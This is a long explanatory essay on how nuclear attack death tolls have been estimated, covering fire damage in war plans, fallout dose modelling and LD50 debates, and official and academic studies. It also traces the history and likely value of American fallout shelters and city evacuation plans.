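Planners had known since 1945 that nuclear weapons burn cities, yet decades later the American war plan still ignored fire damage. Lynn Eden's book *Whole World on Fire* (2004) explains how the military came to predict blast damage in detail but not fire damage, and she defends that explanation in *Response to My Critics* (2006). According to a summary, also titled *Whole World on Fire*, from CISAC, her research centre at Stanford, Eden thinks the main practical consequence was that the government underestimated what its weapons would do and built far more of them than its own war plans required.

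Eden's explanation is based on what she calls organisational frames. An organisation's history and goals determine "what counts as problems", which experts it hires and what sort of answer it will accept. The historian Thomas Hughes, in a review of the book, describes American damage analysts as working within a "blast frame". They recruited people who understood blast and built up data and routines for predicting it. Each improvement made blast easier to calculate, while fire increasingly seemed impossible to put a firm number on.

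Hughes suggested another explanation, that planners found mass fire too horrible to contemplate or feared the public would. Eden had considered and rejected this, having found that military officers were not particularly sensitive about fire and did not worry that the details of their calculations would become public. The way officers discussed the war plan may have made it easier not to ask how many people it would kill. Briefings gave the percentage of each type of target that American forces expected to destroy. When a listener at one briefing asked for the death toll, the officer replied that the subject was "counter-military operations" and went on.

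By the 1980s, Brode, Postol and a few other physicists were treating a mass fire as a single event over a whole region, and thought they could predict its extent about as well as that of blast. A separate group of officials and engineers modelled how fire spread from place to place within a city, and concluded that nobody could predict a firestorm. The second group prevailed, and in 1992 the Pentagon decided not to reconsider how the war plan treated fire.

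Zimmerman thought Eden had mistaken ordinary bureaucratic inertia for a conspiracy. That seems unfair, since inertia is close to what she describes. He also disputed some of her physics. He noted that maps from the US Strategic Bombing Survey show blast destroying a far larger area of Hiroshima than fire did, and that her opening example used a ground burst, which reduces the range of the blast. A correspondent replied in Physics Today's *Book review on fire* that blast starts fires in any bombed city. The Survey's staff had complained that fire damage at Hiroshima hindered their assessment of the blast.

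Some writers have overstated Eden's finding. Milan's *Fire excluded from U.S. nuclear death estimates* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a war planner in the early 1960s, who wrote in 2017 that planners had left fire out of their estimates entirely. Ellsberg thought a realistic death toll for the American attack planned in 1961 would have been at least double the official one. Eden's research mainly concerned damage to targets. If the officials who estimated deaths used Hiroshima's death rates, as later government analysts did, their estimates already included some deaths from fire, and Ellsberg's "entirely" is too strong.

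Eden found Postol and Brode's reasoning more convincing, so she wrote her history as if the scientific question had been settled in their favour. She acknowledged that they might turn out to be wrong.

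## How many would fallout kill?

An attack on missile silos alone would kill mainly through fallout, because the silos are mostly in thinly populated country. Some of the deaths would be hundreds of miles from the nearest silo. In March 1974 the Defense Department estimated 15,000 to 25,000 casualties from a "limited" attack on military targets, and sixteen months later it estimated up to 16.3 million deaths.

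### From the explosion to the dose

A fallout estimate starts with the amount of radioactive material the explosions produce. Most of it comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Analysts usually assume that fission supplies half of a weapon's yield, which is a guess about another country's weapons. In *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, a study of China's missile silos, Philippe and Stepanov (2023) wrote that the fission yield of each explosion could be 0.3 to 2.4 times the value they had chosen.

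Wind determines where fallout lands. In *Limited Nuclear War*, the physicists Drell and von Hippel (1976) described the fallout from a one-megaton ground burst. The cloud rises to about eight miles, and the heavier particles take about eight hours on average to come down, so a wind of 20 miles an hour carries them about 160 miles. Wind also varies with height, which spreads the particles sideways, typically into a band 25 miles wide at a distance of 100 miles.

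Changes in the weather can move bands of fallout a long way. For an attack on a missile field in Missouri, Drell and von Hippel mapped the zone where at least half the people indoors would die. It stretched to the border between Illinois and Indiana with an average wind of 20 miles an hour, and to Virginia with 60 miles an hour. The Defense Department calculated that typical March winds would cause three times as many casualties as typical June winds. Rain brings fallout down in intense patches and spares other places, and hills and buildings create hot spots. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that nobody could determine the winds accurately before an attack, or even after one.

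Whether fallout kills people depends heavily on where they are. In 1954 a 15-megaton American test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific spread fallout over Rongelap Atoll, about 100 miles downwind. The islanders, who were at the southern end, became severely ill. Drell and von Hippel thought the radiation at the northern end would almost certainly have killed them.

To add up the dose over time, modellers describe the weakening of fallout with a simple rule:

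dose rate after t hours = dose rate after one hour × t^(−1.2)

Radiation from fallout declines rapidly at first, then more slowly. Where fallout arrives ten hours after the explosion, 40 percent of the dose that a person would eventually receive is still to come after four days, and 25 percent after 40 days. The calculated dose therefore depends on the period it covers.

The body repairs some of the damage during exposure. The government's standard fallout model, WSEG-10, assumes that the body can repair 90 percent of radiation damage, and that it repairs 3.3 percent of the remaining repairable damage each day. Damage builds up until repair overtakes it, and the highest level it reaches determines the chance of death. According to Daugherty and colleagues, the Princeton group behind the fire model in the previous section, leaving out repair would raise the dose over six months by 30 to 60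 percent.

The analyst then chooses protection factors for the population. Daugherty and colleagues assumed that half of all Americans would have an effective protection factor of 3, roughly that of an ordinary house, and half a factor of 10. Some civil defence advocates spoke of factors above 100, which Daugherty and colleagues thought unrealistic because people would have to leave their shelters. Someone who spent two days in a perfect shelter and then went outside for two hours a day would still have an overall protection factor of only about 20. Contaminated food and water would add to the dose.

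For example, suppose that the LD50 is 350 rads. (The rad is a unit of absorbed dose, practically equal to the rem for fallout's gamma radiation, and 100 rads make one gray.) Where the outdoor dose is 3,500 rads, the better-sheltered half of the population receives 350 rads, and half of them die. The others receive more than 1,000 rads and nearly all die, so about three-quarters of the population dies in total. Where the outdoor dose is 1,050 rads, the less-sheltered half receives 350 rads, and about a quarter of the population dies. Where the outdoor dose is below 300 rads, few people die of radiation sickness.

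### How much radiation kills half the people exposed to it?

Since the Second World War, official American estimates have normally put the LD50, the dose that kills half of those exposed, at 450 rads for people without intensive medical treatment. By the 1980s radiation specialists considered that near the top of the plausible range. The medical researchers Cronkite and Bond had already proposed 350 rads. They compared changes in the blood of Marshall Islanders, whom the 1954 test had accidentally exposed to 175 rads, with changes in dogs exposed in the laboratory, and assumed that human death rates would rise with dose as the dogs' did.

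The argument for a still lower LD50 came from Hiroshima. In the early 1980s scientists at the Livermore laboratory found that earlier researchers had overestimated the radiation doses there, which meant that people had died after smaller doses than previously thought. The physicist Joseph Rotblat used the new figures to calculate an LD50 of 220 rads. *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks* (Scientific American, 1988), by members of the Princeton group with Postol, reports that Japanese researchers then re-examined more than 3,000 people who had been close to the explosion but had escaped severe burns and blast injuries, and estimated the LD50 at 250 rads.

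One objection is that the survivors of Hiroshima were living through a catastrophe, and radiation alone might not have killed so many of them. Daugherty and colleagues accepted that this could explain Rotblat's low figure, but they saw it as a reason to use a low value, because survivors of a nuclear attack would also be hungry, in shock, perhaps cold, and without antibiotics or transfusions. This argument is strongest for an attack that wrecks the whole country. It is a little weaker for people hundreds of miles from a strike on silos alone, whose hospitals would still be standing but overwhelmed by millions of patients.

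Daugherty and colleagues ran their calculations with LD50s of 250, 350 and 450 rads. A lower LD50 enlarges the area in which people die.

### Schlesinger and the Senate

The public argument about fallout deaths began with a passage in the Pentagon's budget report for 1975. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, argued that the United States needed more ways to respond to a limited attack on military targets that caused "relatively few civilian casualties". When a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked him on 4 March 1974 what he meant by "relatively few", he said he was talking about casualties of 15,000, 20,000 or 25,000. He never explained where the numbers came from. In Scientific American's *What Would It Mean to 'Absorb' a Nuclear Attack?*, von Hippel recalled them as estimates of deaths, but in 1986 he and his Princeton colleagues quoted Schlesinger as saying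 "casualties".

In the same testimony, Schlesinger suggested that such a strike might cause hundreds of thousands of casualties, compared with tens or hundreds of millions in an all-out war. Several senators doubted even that estimate, and Clifford Case of New Jersey asked what the calculations were based on.

Schlesinger returned on 11 September with computer results that put the deaths from an attack on all 1,054 American missile silos at about 800,000. He rounded this to about a million, added another 500,000 if the Soviet Union also attacked the bomber bases, and contrasted it with the 95 to 100 million deaths he expected from an all-out attack. The silo estimate relied on good shelter. The Pentagon's analysts assumed that about 60 percent of Americans would reach the best shelter in their area, that the rest would have a protection factor of 3, and that people would stay sheltered for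 30 days. They also used August winds.

The committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment to check the work. Its expert panel, led by Jerome Wiesner, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, included Drell and reported in February 1975. The panel thought the casualty estimates were "substantially too low" for the attacks considered. It doubted that city dwellers knew where their shelters were, or that the shelters held a month's supplies. It also complained that the Pentagon had modelled an attack no serious Soviet planner would choose, since it was not designed to do the most damage to American forces. The panel asked for new calculations with ground bursts at the silos and more realistic assumptions about shelter.

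In July 1975 the Defense Department sent the committee a new estimate that an attack on the silos alone would kill 5.6 million people, seven times the estimate of the previous September. The analysts had reduced the protection factors by a quarter, replaced August winds with March winds and changed the assumed attack. A wider attack that included bomber and missile-submarine bases would kill between 3.2 and 16.3 million. With much larger weapons, an attack on the silos alone could kill 18.3 million. In the department's sensitivity tests, ground bursts could cause four times as many fallout deaths as air bursts, and halving everyone's protection factor raised deaths by more than 50 percent.

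Drell and von Hippel considered even these figures serious underestimates, because they left out cancers and the breakdown of services that people depend on. They also argued that an attack small enough to cause few casualties would achieve nothing militarily. The revised estimates were still far below the 95 to 100 million that Schlesinger gave for an all-out attack, so he was right that the two kinds of war differed. But he had also suggested that the public could regard the smaller attack as limited, and the department's own recalculation made that very hard to maintain.

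### The range in 1979

In its 1979 report for the same committee, the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed executive-branch studies made between 1974 and 1978. Estimated deaths within 30 days ranged from 2 million to 20 million for an attack on the silos, and from 2 million to 22 million for an attack that also hit bomber and submarine bases. The agency was certain that the wider attack would kill more people, but the studies made different assumptions about weather, shelter and weapons, which hid the increase.

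Most of the range came from different assumptions about shelter. The estimate was 22 million deaths if people had only the protection of everyday life, a factor of about 3, and 2 million if the entire population moved into shelters with a factor of at least 25. The agency thought it more reasonable to assume that people would use the existing shelters near them, in which case 14 million would die.

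The agency declined to pick a best estimate but doubted both ends of the range. Deaths below 8 to 10 million required "quite optimistic assumptions", and the highest figures were plausible only if the attack came without a preceding crisis, which would have given the government time to teach people about fallout. The Defense Department's highest figure was also based on larger weapons than American intelligence thought the Soviet Union had. Peter Sharfman, who directed the study, wrote in *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war* (Physics Today, 1979) that some older studies were based on very many Soviet warheads of 25 megatons. His staff expected more warheads, most of them smaller.

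### The Princeton study and the Pentagon's numbers

Until the mid-1980s nobody outside the government could check such calculations independently. Daugherty and colleagues built their own tools, using the government's fallout model, wind data and census files, and published the results in 1986. They estimated that a Soviet attack on American nuclear forces, using almost 3,000 warheads with a total yield of about 1,340 megatons, would cause 13 to 34 million deaths and 25 to 64 million casualties. They assumed that everyone who received a potentially lethal dose would become seriously ill.

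The bottom of their range was close to the top of the Pentagon's, and they went through the assumptions to find out why. They first considered an attack on the silos alone, using the Pentagon's LD50 and ignoring cancer, as its analysts had done. This gave 4.9 million deaths with February winds. The Pentagon had estimated 5.6 million with March winds and roughly similar assumptions about shelter. The agreement suggests the arithmetic was sound, although both groups relied on government methods and could have made the same errors.

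The larger totals differed because the assumptions did:

| Assumption | Defense Department (1975), highest estimate for a wide attack | Daugherty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Silos, bomber bases and missile-submarine bases | The same, with command and warning sites, weapon depots and more naval ports |
| Shelter | Similar to the Princeton assumption | Half the population at a protection factor of 3, half at 10 |
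| Blast and burns | Overpressure model | Overpressure and conflagration models |
| LD50 | 450 rads | 250, 350 and 450 rads |
| Later cancer deaths | Left out | Included |
| Winds | March | February, May, August and October |
| Deaths | 16.3 million | 13–34 million |

Most of the differences raise the Princeton total, but the choice of winds raised the Pentagon's. The Pentagon used March winds, which tend to produce the most deaths from attacks on the silos. According to Daugherty and colleagues, its narrower list of targets offset that increase. Many of the additional targets in the Princeton study are near large cities. They accounted for a large share of its deaths, including many from blast and fire. The lowest Pentagon figure, 3.2 million, apparently came from the optimistic shelter assumption that the panel had criticised.

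Daugherty and colleagues described the published Pentagon figures as significant underestimates. They were plainly right about cancer, since leaving those deaths out assumes them to be zero. But the LD50 and the extent of fire were open questions, and the 34 million estimate required the deadliest choice on all three, along with unfavourable winds. It therefore does not show that the Pentagon miscounted the same attack by a factor of two. The 13 million estimate was not an extreme lower limit, because it still assumed that the attack included the extra targets near cities and that people had only modest shelter. The researchers also left out the airfields to which American bombers would scatter in a crisis, which would have raised the whole range.

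The group's 1988 article gave 12 to 27 million deaths for much the same attack, about half of them from fallout and the rest from blast and fire. It listed cancer deaths separately, at one to eight million over the survivors' lifetimes, which probably accounts for most of the drop from 34 million.

### A year of weather

*Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack* (Scientific American, 2023), by Sébastien Philippe, then at Princeton, reconsiders an attack on the silos. The United States now keeps 400 land-based missiles in 450 silos across five states. One argument for keeping them, made by the air force chief of staff in 1978, is that they form "a great sponge" of targets that would absorb an enemy's warheads. In March 2023 the air force published more than 3,000 pages on the environmental effects of replacing the missiles, but did not cover the effects of an enemy attack on them. FEMA no longer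 publishes nationwide assessments of the risk from a nuclear attack.

Earlier studies had relied on typical winds for a month or a season. Philippe and his colleagues simulated an attack on all 450 silos with 800-kiloton ground bursts, using the weather from each day of 2021. According to the method page for the project, the Brown Institute for Media Innovation's *Under the Nuclear Cloud*, they used HYSPLIT, a program from the government's weather and ocean agency that follows particles through archived weather, including rain. They tracked the fallout for 48 hours and added up the outdoor dose over four days. They then reduced the dose according to the kinds of buildings people live in and applied an LD50, the dose that kills half the people exposed, of 4 grays (400 rads).

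Estimated deaths ranged from 340,000 for an attack on 1 July to 4.6 million for one on 2 December, with an average of 1.4 million. Philippe wrote in the main text of the article that acute radiation would kill "several million" people, which fits the worse days but not the average. All these figures assume that people have warning and can stay sheltered for at least four days. Without suitable shelter, he wrote, twice as many could die.

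The average is well below the 4.9 and 5.6 million of the older studies of silos. One reason is that the country had more than twice as many silos in the 1970s. Another is that Philippe's team counted only the first four days' dose, and Drell and von Hippel estimated that a good part of the dose would come later. The team also left out cancers, radiation from the explosions themselves, and the effect of medical care or its absence. The published figures for the United States use only one LD50, so they do not show how much the total would rise with an LD50 of 250 rads. The companion study of China, which added up doses over two weeks, shows the effect of shelter more clearly. The average death toll there was 4.6 million with shelter and 18 million without it.

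Weapons tests give some support to models of where fallout lands. *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (2023) used HYSPLIT to reconstruct the fallout from 94 American tests between 1945 and 1962, and found strong agreement for tests on towers and at the surface. The tests can't show how many people would stay in shelter after an attack, so estimating deaths from dose still depends on assumptions about shelter and the LD50.

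### At risk and dead are different numbers

The most widely reported figure from Philippe's work was 300 million. The press release, Scientific American's *Devastating potential impact on US population of an attack* (2023), said that one to two million people would probably die of acute radiation exposure and that a further 300 million would be "at risk of lethal fallout". Some reports merged the two claims, including one in Nature World News, which said that fallout might kill more than 300 million people in the United States alone.

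The 300 million, who include people in Canada and Mexico, live where dangerous fallout could land on at least one day of the year. The worst-case map shows each place on the worst of its 365 simulated days. No single attack could produce that map, because the wind that carries fallout to one region carries it away from another. Most people in North America live where the chance of an outdoor dose above 1 gray is about 1 percent.

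The press release also used "lethal" broadly, for outdoor doses of at least 1 gray (100 rads), 1,000 times the annual limit for the public. Some people would die at that dose, but it is only a third of the 300 rem at which the Office of Technology Assessment expected 10 percent to die. Most people would also be indoors, where they would receive less. About three million people live where the outdoor dose could reach 8 grays, which would kill nearly everyone who received it.

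### Work in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel to carry out its first assessment of the effects of nuclear war in more than forty years, and Philippe became the panel's scientific secretary. By then he was moving from maps of fallout to models that link it with fire, food and the economy. *Sébastien Philippe receives over $550,000 to advance nuclear war effects modeling* (Sarajian, 2026) reported that the funding would pay for open tools that outsiders can check, unlike the secret government models.

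In June 2026 Philippe brought 28 specialists to the University of Wisconsin–Madison to write plausible war scenarios and run them through simulations of deaths, fallout and fire. *Experts gather at UW–Madison to accelerate research on nuclear war effects* (Sarajian, 2026) gives no totals from the exercise. The participants agreed that they could model many effects in far more detail than a decade earlier. Their remaining uncertainties included how cities burn, how well infrastructure would hold up and what governments would decide in a fast-moving crisis.

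Modellers may also have to assume a different attack. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range warheads, expired on 5 February 2026. Philippe told Wisconsin Public Radio, in *Wisconsin Lies in Path of Nuclear Fallout, UW Research Shows* (2026), that he thought a new arms race had already begun, with China building silos and the United States likely to load more warheads onto its missiles.

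## How much would shelters reduce the death toll?

Government studies from the 1970s suggest that shelters near people's homes would save roughly 20 to 45 million lives in an all-out attack, but that 76 to 145 million people would still die. Many of the dead would be in cities, where a basement that keeps out radiation may not keep out blast or fire. Pentagon estimates of deaths from an attack on missile silos changed by millions when the analysts changed their assumptions about shelter.

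### The argument for a national programme

American civil defence officials first wanted shelters against blast. In 1951 they asked Congress for $403 million, including $250 million to begin a shelter system, and received less than $32 million, according to *American Civil Defense 1945* (Blanchard, 1985), a history published by FEMA. The 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini showed that lethal fallout could cover thousands of square miles, and interest shifted to simpler shelters that would protect people only from radiation.

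By 1957 the civil defence agency was proposing a $32 billion national shelter system. That April the National Security Council authorised several studies of shelter and civil defence. One of them became known as the Gaither Report, after the panel's chairman, H. Rowan Gaither (State Department, *Editorial Note*).

An appendix to the Gaither Committee's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957) compares shelter programmes by cost. The committee considered an attack in which 2,500 megatons reached a mixture of military and civilian targets. It estimated that about half the population would be casualties without protection, and that fallout shelters for everyone would cost about $25 billion and "save nearly half the casualties". In an attack on military targets alone, the shelters might save 50 million lives. The committee did not distinguish between casualties and deaths, so it is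 unclear how many deaths the shelters would prevent in the first case. It knew of no other defence likely to save as many lives for the money. People would also have between one and five hours after the explosions to reach a fallout shelter, whereas a blast shelter helps only those already inside.

In *How Many Can Be Saved*, Herman Kahn (1959), a strategist at the research institute RAND, rejected the common belief that an all-out nuclear war would inevitably annihilate both sides. He expected "a limited catastrophe", whose size might depend sharply on what the country had done beforehand. He thought that for the following ten or fifteen years, a feasible mix of military and civil defences could come close to preserving a reasonable semblance of pre-war society.

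Kahn was describing a study he had carried out with colleagues. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) gave a second reason for protecting civilians: it might give the United States more freedom of action in peacetime foreign policy. The Gaither Committee likewise thought shelters would strengthen an enemy's belief that the United States was ready to retaliate. But critics thought that building shelters would make a country appear willing to fight a nuclear war, and so make one more likely.

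Both arguments applied only for a limited time. Kahn was confident only about the next decade or so. The Gaither Committee was more pessimistic, warning that from the early 1970s each side might be able to kill nearly all of the other's city dwellers, even if they were in blast shelters.

Eisenhower rejected the shelter programme. Blanchard attributes this to his wish for balanced budgets and calmer relations with Moscow, and to opposition from advisers such as Dulles. A later committee's memorandum, published in the State Department's records, recommended research and prototype shelters, but the committee did not want officials to assume that the federal government would build shelters nationwide.

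### What the government built

Kennedy revived the idea in May 1961. He called shelters insurance against an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accident, but did not claim that they would deter an attack. On 25 July, during the Berlin crisis, he spoke on television about what people should do "if bombs begin to fall". According to *Fear of Fallout* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, that speech gave the shelter campaign a huge boost.

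Congress approved all of the $207.6 million he requested that year, and surveyors began looking for suitable space in existing buildings. By November 1963 they had found room for 104 million people in more than 125,000 buildings, caves, mines and tunnels, according to a Department of Defense booklet (1963). About 70 percent of the space was above ground, in the inner parts of multistorey buildings. The government's supplies for each space were 10,000 calories of biscuit and carbohydrate supplement, 14 quarts of water and a share of medical and sanitation kits, and cost $2.42. The department counted 26 million spaces as "fully or partially stocked". Blanchard gives 14 million, probably leaving out the partially stocked ones.

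Congress would not pay for new shelters. Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the money, said in 1963, "We're not building any fallout shelters, period." The House passed a bill to subsidise shelters in schools, hospitals and other public buildings, but a Senate subcommittee shelved it the following year. From then on the civil defence office could only find, license, mark and stock existing space.

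Fallout shelters do the most good outside the areas that blast and fire would destroy, but American shelters were concentrated in the major cities, where blast and fire would be worst. *Activities and Status of Civil Defense in the United States* (1971), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found 2.5 spaces for every person in those cities and fewer than 0.4 elsewhere. It also criticised the civil defence office for treating every place as equally vulnerable when it set its priorities. The Defense Department nevertheless estimated that the existing shelters would save 18 to 30 million lives.

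By 1979 the food stored in the shelters had passed its shelf life, and officials planned to restock them during a crisis. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the country had, on paper, more than enough shelter space for its entire population, but that nobody thought its civil defence was effective.

### An all-out attack with and without shelter

The Defense Department estimated in a 1963 booklet that a full system of fallout shelters would raise the number of survivors from 60 million to 110 million in a mid-sized attack on military, urban and industrial targets, and from 30 million to 100 million in the heaviest attack. The estimates assume that 10 percent of people would not go to a shelter and that many others would arrive late or leave the best-protected areas too soon.

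They were less careful about fire, leaving out deaths from fires that spread beyond the area of blast damage. They also left out the protection that buildings and shelters would give against blast. They said the two omissions offset each other but gave no calculation to support this. If Postol was right about very large fires, the omitted fires would kill far more people in the cities than buildings and shelters would save from blast.

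The best-known comparison is the one that the Office of Technology Assessment published in 1979. It set out estimates from three agencies for a Soviet attack on military and economic targets with thousands of warheads, most of them of a megaton or more. All the figures are deaths within 30 days:

| Agency | Deaths with no civil defence | Deaths if people use shelters near home |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department (1977) | 155–165 million | 110–145 million |
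| Defense Civil Preparedness Agency (1978) | 122 million | 100 million |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | 105–131 million | 76–85 million |

If the ends of the ranges correspond, shelter saves about 20 to 46 million people. The agencies' estimates of deaths are much lower if the cities are evacuated, but that depends on several days' warning. Even with "no civil defence", not everyone is in the open. In related studies of attacks on nuclear forces, analysts gave a population without a civil defence programme a protection factor of 3.

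The largest disagreement in the middle column comes from assumptions about the type of explosion. Air bursts cause far less fallout than ground bursts. The Defense Department assumed that every weapon was a ground burst, the civil preparedness agency assumed that half were, and the arms control agency assumed that about 60 percent were air bursts. The attacks were otherwise broadly similar, so tens of millions of deaths in the highest total depend on whether the Soviet Union would have chosen ground or air bursts.

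The Office of Technology Assessment explained in an appendix that the agencies also disagreed about shelter. Some calculations assumed that 90 percent of the population would use the available shelters, and others only 66 percent. In the studies of attacks on nuclear forces, one set of analysts assumed protection factors of 10 to 1,000, while another assumed factors as low as 5 for about half of the rural population.

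The readiness of Soviet forces mattered about as much as shelter. With 90 percent of Americans in shelters, 35 percent of the population would die if the Soviet Union attacked with the forces it kept ready every day, and 50 percent if it first brought all its forces to readiness. The 35 percent figure appears to correspond to the arms control agency's 76 million deaths, and the 50 percent figure to the Defense Department's 110 million. If so, part of the gap between the two agencies in the right-hand column comes from different assumptions about Soviet readiness rather than about shelter.

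The appendix advises readers to pay more attention to the relative numbers than to the absolute ones, because most of the factors missing from the calculations would increase the deaths. But the relative numbers can also mislead about the benefit of shelter, because a person who survives 30 days in a basement and then starves is counted as saved by the shelter.

### When blast and fire cause most of the deaths

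Shelters save fewer people when less fallout lands near them. *Projected US Casualties and Destruction of US Medical Services* (Helfand, Forrow and colleagues, 2002) considered an attack by the 2,000 Russian warheads that the group believed were on high alert. They used software and data from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental organisation, and assumed that each warhead had a yield of 550 kilotons and that a quarter would fail. Most of the warheads were aimed at missile silos and their launch centres in thinly populated country.

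Their total was 52 million deaths, give or take 2 million, with another 9 million people injured. They also calculated how many people the fallout from the missile fields would kill, for four kinds of shelter and two assumptions about how much of each weapon's yield comes from fission:

| Where people are | Shelter factor | Fallout deaths, 50 percent fission | Fallout deaths, 80 percent fission |
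|---|---|---|---|
| No shelter | 1 | 1,285,000 | 1,848,000 |
| Single-storey house | 4 | 402,000 | 509,000 |
| Multistorey building | 7 | 312,000 | 371,000 |
| Basement | 40 | 65,000 | 87,000 |

At the more commonly cited 50 percent, moving everyone from the open into basements would prevent about 95 percent of the fallout deaths. But the total of 52 million would hardly change, because blast, fire and direct radiation from the explosions cause nearly all the deaths. The number of lives saved is smaller than the margin of error. Helfand and colleagues used a version of the conflagration model, so in their estimate basements inside the fire zone save almost nobody.

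The physicians' fallout figures are probably too low, because they added up the dose over only 48 hours and used a high LD50, 4.5 sieverts (450 rem). Philippe's average for an attack on the silos with somewhat larger weapons is 1.4 million deaths, more than three times the table's figure for people in houses. The physicians' main point would still hold after a correction of that size, since fallout deaths would have to rise more than tenfold to match the prompt deaths.

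The results differ from those of the 1979 studies mainly because the assumed attacks differ. Cold War planners assumed larger weapons, many or all of them exploding at ground level, in and around cities as well as missile fields. Fallout was one of the main causes of death in those scenarios, and shelter could save tens of millions of people. In the 2002 scenario, most of the fallout lands in sparsely populated regions. FEMA's planning estimates for 1990 also attributed a small share of deaths to fallout. Evans (1990) reported in *Civil Defense Home Shelters* that the agency expected blast and heat to kill one American in three and fallout one in 25, assuming some warning but little protection beyond ducking and covering.

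### Would people reach shelter and stay in it?

Estimates of how well an ordinary basement protects people from fallout radiation vary considerably. The Office of Technology Assessment used a protection factor of 10, Helfand and colleagues used 40, and Evans, an air force major whose thesis argued for home shelters, cited at least 20. Part of the difference is that a basement under a large building has more concrete and earth around it than one under a wooden house.

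About eight inches of concrete or twelve inches of packed soil cuts the radiation from fallout to a tenth, and each further layer of the same thickness cuts it to a tenth again, so three layers cut it to a thousandth. The government recommended that a home fallout shelter cut radiation to a fortieth or less. About half of American homes had basements, mostly in the northern states, so many people in the South would have had to make do with an inner room or a larger building.

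Evans relied on a 1987 model by two academics, Robert Ehrlich and James Ring, who simulated an attack of more than 6,500 megatons to test whether a population that had made almost no preparations could survive fallout. They concluded that moderate protection would save nearly everyone outside the areas at risk from blast, and that the time people spent in a shelter mattered more than its design. Close to an explosion, fallout arrives early and is very intense, but it delivers more of its total dose in the first hours and days, so even a modest basement is valuable if people go there quickly.

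Even a deep basement with a protection factor of 1,000 does not protect people while they are outside looking for water, food or relatives, and they may carry fallout back in on their shoes and clothes. The Princeton group's factors of 3 and 10 are therefore more believable for a whole population than the factor of 40 that engineers can build.

People need supplies to stay inside. The shelters of the 1960s had about two weeks' worth, but by 1979 officials intended to restock them only when a crisis came. Ehrlich and Ring accepted that hunger or thirst might drive people out before it was safe. They also assumed that all the weapons exploded at about the same time. If attacks continued for days or weeks, fresh fallout would force people to stay inside longer. The government studies of the 1970s similarly assumed one Soviet strike and one American reply, although the Office of Technology Assessment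 thought a longer war more likely.

To reach shelter, people would have to know that an attack was under way and where to go. In 1979 almost half of the population lived where outdoor sirens or other signals could warn them within 15 minutes of a national alert, and the system for passing on warnings was inadequate in many places. The 1975 panel doubted that city dwellers knew where their shelters were. Analysts assumed that 66 or 90 percent of people would reach shelter, but both figures were guesses. The Office of Technology Assessment questioned whether people would react as the computer models assumed.

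Some people might be better protected than the models assume, because families with several hours before the fallout arrived could pile earth against basement walls and increase their protection several times over. But most of the reasons to doubt the models suggest that shelters would save fewer lives than estimated, especially in badly damaged places, where people would have the least time and information and often no intact building.

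### What blast shelters could add

Fallout shelters do not protect the people closest to the explosions. In the heavy attack that the Defense Department mapped in 1963, 21 percent of the population lived where the blast pressure would exceed 12 psi, and 2 percent of them would survive the blast. Another 18 percent lived where the pressure would be between 5 and 12 psi, and 60 percent of them would survive.

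The Gaither Committee thought that blast shelters might cut casualties to about 10 percent of the population, for $20 to 30 billion on top of the $25 billion for fallout shelters. It did not recommend building them yet. Engineers knew too little about the design, and missiles would leave people little time to get inside. In 1963 the Department of Defense costed a smaller programme of 130 million blast-resistant spaces in 100 cities, with fallout protection elsewhere. The shelters would withstand 30 psi in city centres and 10 psi in the suburbs. The whole programme came to $18.75 billion, or $255 for each life saved, against $48 for fallout shelters alone. (Fallout protection had become far cheaper since 1957 because the department now planned to use existing buildings.)

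These estimates depend on the attack matching what the planners imagined, on people having enough warning, and on the effects of fire. A shelter inside a mass fire must keep out heat and carbon monoxide, and Evans noted that its air may have to come from openings well away from any burning building. The carbon monoxide deaths in German shelters suggest that people could still die inside a shelter strong enough to resist blast. The staff of a congressional committee wrote in 1976 that weapon yields and accuracy had increased so much since 1957 that blast shelters would have to be much stronger and considerably more expensive. The GAO found that by 1971 the government was doing nothing beyond research to protect people from blast and heat.

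### Current federal advice

The government no longer runs a national programme of fallout shelters. FEMA tells people to get inside the nearest solid building, go to the basement or the middle, and stay there for at least 24 hours unless officials give other instructions. Its 2022 planning manual treats a protection factor of 10 as adequate. This advice is for one or a few explosions. After a single explosion, the most dangerous fallout covers a limited area and weakens quickly, and rescuers from undamaged places can tell people when to leave and which way to go.

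Taking shelter immediately would still be right in a much larger attack, because the first day's dose is the heaviest nearly everywhere, but 24 hours would often be too short. In the hypothetical attack that the Defense Department mapped in 1963, lethal or dangerous levels of fallout covered about three-quarters of the country's land. People in the worst areas would have had to stay in shelter for one to two weeks, and many who left sooner would have had nowhere safe to go.

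## How much would evacuating the cities reduce it?

Official estimates of deaths from an all-out attack are lowest when the cities are evacuated first. In the studies that the Office of Technology Assessment compared in 1979, the Defense Department expected 40 to 55 million deaths with evacuation, compared with 110 to 145 million if people used shelters near home. The Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, then the Pentagon's civil defence agency, expected 20 million compared with 100 million. Both assumed the evacuation would succeed.

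### How crisis relocation would have worked

The agency turned to evacuation in the early 1970s because it had decided that the country could not afford blast shelters for everyone near a likely target, that existing buildings already offered a good deal of protection from fallout, and that a period of tension would very probably come before an attack. Under the plan, called crisis relocation, people would move out of reach of blast and fire during that period.

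By the early 1980s FEMA, which had taken over civil defence in 1979, had identified about 400 high-risk areas with some 145 million residents, two-thirds of the population. The plan was to send them to nearby "host areas", many of them small towns. GAO's *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984) explains that FEMA counted on having three to seven days to move them after the president and governors gave the order. FEMA thought a surprise attack highly unlikely, because Soviet leaders would want to empty their own cities first, which would take at least a week and reveal the planned attack.

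Host areas did not have enough fallout shelter for the evacuees, so they would have had to improve existing buildings themselves, mainly by piling earth against and on top of them. Sullivan, Hulburt and colleagues (1979), in *Civil Defense Needs of High-Risk Areas of the United States*, estimated that this would take about a cubic yard of earth per person, or 70 to 100 buckets. Families could also dig covered trenches. The civil defence agency had about four dozen families try this and concluded that any family could do it in a day or two.

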